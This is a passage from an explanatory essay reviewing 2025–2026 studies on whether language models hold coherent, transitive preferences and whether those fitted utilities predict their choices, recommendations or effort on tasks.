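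*Space-time embedded intelligence*, a theory by Orseau and Mark Ring, does badly on all three tests. It treats the agent as a string of bits inside a computed world and defines the best agent as the string that would earn the most reward over its lifetime. Which string is best depends on the kind of computer. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, the best string would probably look nothing like the best string elsewhere. The string that does best across many possible worlds may not work in ours, and it may have no chance to learn. Wyeth also knows of no good continuous version. Evolutionary algorithms, which vary and select whole programs, are a rough approximation, but they have fallen well behind other methods.

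### Measuring the preferences of language models

Researchers can test whether existing AI systems have coherent preferences, as this view predicts. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers swapped the order of the options to account for bias towards one position.

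They then fitted a statistical model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or about 84 per cent.

The largest language models tested had cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in less than 1 per cent of cases. Random choices would produce such cycles a quarter of the time. Larger models also assigned gambles utilities closer to the average utility of their outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility, as estimated from their choices, more than 60 per cent of the time.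 Some of the values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States.

Later studies also found few cycles. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores from 0.957 for a small Qwen model to a perfect 1.000 for OpenAI's frontier models. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which covers 20 models, more capable models had fewer cycles on questions from Quora, with a correlation of −0.67. But some models strongly tended to pick an option for its position. Without them, the correlation weakened to −0.60, and on a second set of questions it was only −0.25, which chance could easily produce with 13 models. So part of the trend may come from more capable models considering both options, rather than from their having more coherent values.

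### Harder tests of coherence

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models' preferences carry over to new cases. A model that prefers saving 100 hectares of forest to funding a museum, for example, should also prefer saving 200 hectares to funding the museum. The researchers wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each better than the one before, and had models choose between every statement and each of the same 30 alternatives, 20 times per pair. A model passed for a given ladder and alternative if its rate of choosing the ladder's statement never fell from one step to the next.

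The average pass rate was 59.5 per cent. Yet when two statements from the same ladder competed directly, the models chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time. Greater size didn't reliably help, but reasoning before answering did, at least for GPT-5.4:

| Size of GPT-5.4 | Pass rate without reasoning | Pass rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

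A single lost choice out of 20 can make a model fail the test. A model also passes if its choices stay the same all the way up the ladder, because the test checks only for falls. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, 80.1 per cent, but its choices changed little from the bottom of the ladders to the top. The pass rates are therefore a poor way to rank the models. The reversals are better evidence of incoherence, since they conflict with the models' direct comparisons.

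Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked whether a single ranking plus random noise could explain inconsistencies in language models' preferences. If the noise is the same for every item, a model that picks A over B 80 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time should pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. Seven open-weight models broke this rule in nearly every test, by more than chance would explain. Their choices sometimes formed cycles. When gpt-oss-20b had to choose whom a runaway car should kill, it sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

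Mazeika and colleagues' statistical model is consistent with part of this evidence. It allows more noise for some outcomes than for others, so it can break the 80 per cent rule too. But the model always gives the outcome with the higher average utility the higher probability of being chosen, so it can't produce a stable cycle like the one in the car example.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model contains several coherent rankings and draws on a different one each time, like a board whose members each have their own ranking. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. But the rankings needn't represent conflicting values. Two of the models needed about three rankings even when asked which of two American cities has more people, though there is only one correct ranking of cities by population.

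### Do the preferences affect behaviour?

An agent that maximises utility should work harder for an outcome it values more, if it believes that its work affects that outcome. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first fitted a ranking of outcomes for each model, which predicted 94.4 per cent of its choices on new pairs. They then asked the models to write competition entries, which were essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Three other language models compared the entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

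| First prompt compared with second | How often the judges preferred work from the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort, no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, "a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, no outcome | 40.5% |

The high-ranked outcomes made no reliable difference to any model's writing on any task. The appeal for effort did improve the writing, so the models were able to write better and the judges were able to notice. The models also wrote worse when the sponsor would fund harmful causes, so they did respond to what the sponsor would fund. But they may have treated the competition as fictional, in which case even an agent that cared about the outcomes would have had no reason to try harder.

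Slama and colleagues found in 2026 that models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Fitted utilities seem to predict what a model will choose or recommend better than how hard it will work. A model can give coherent answers about which outcomes are better without acting to bring them about.
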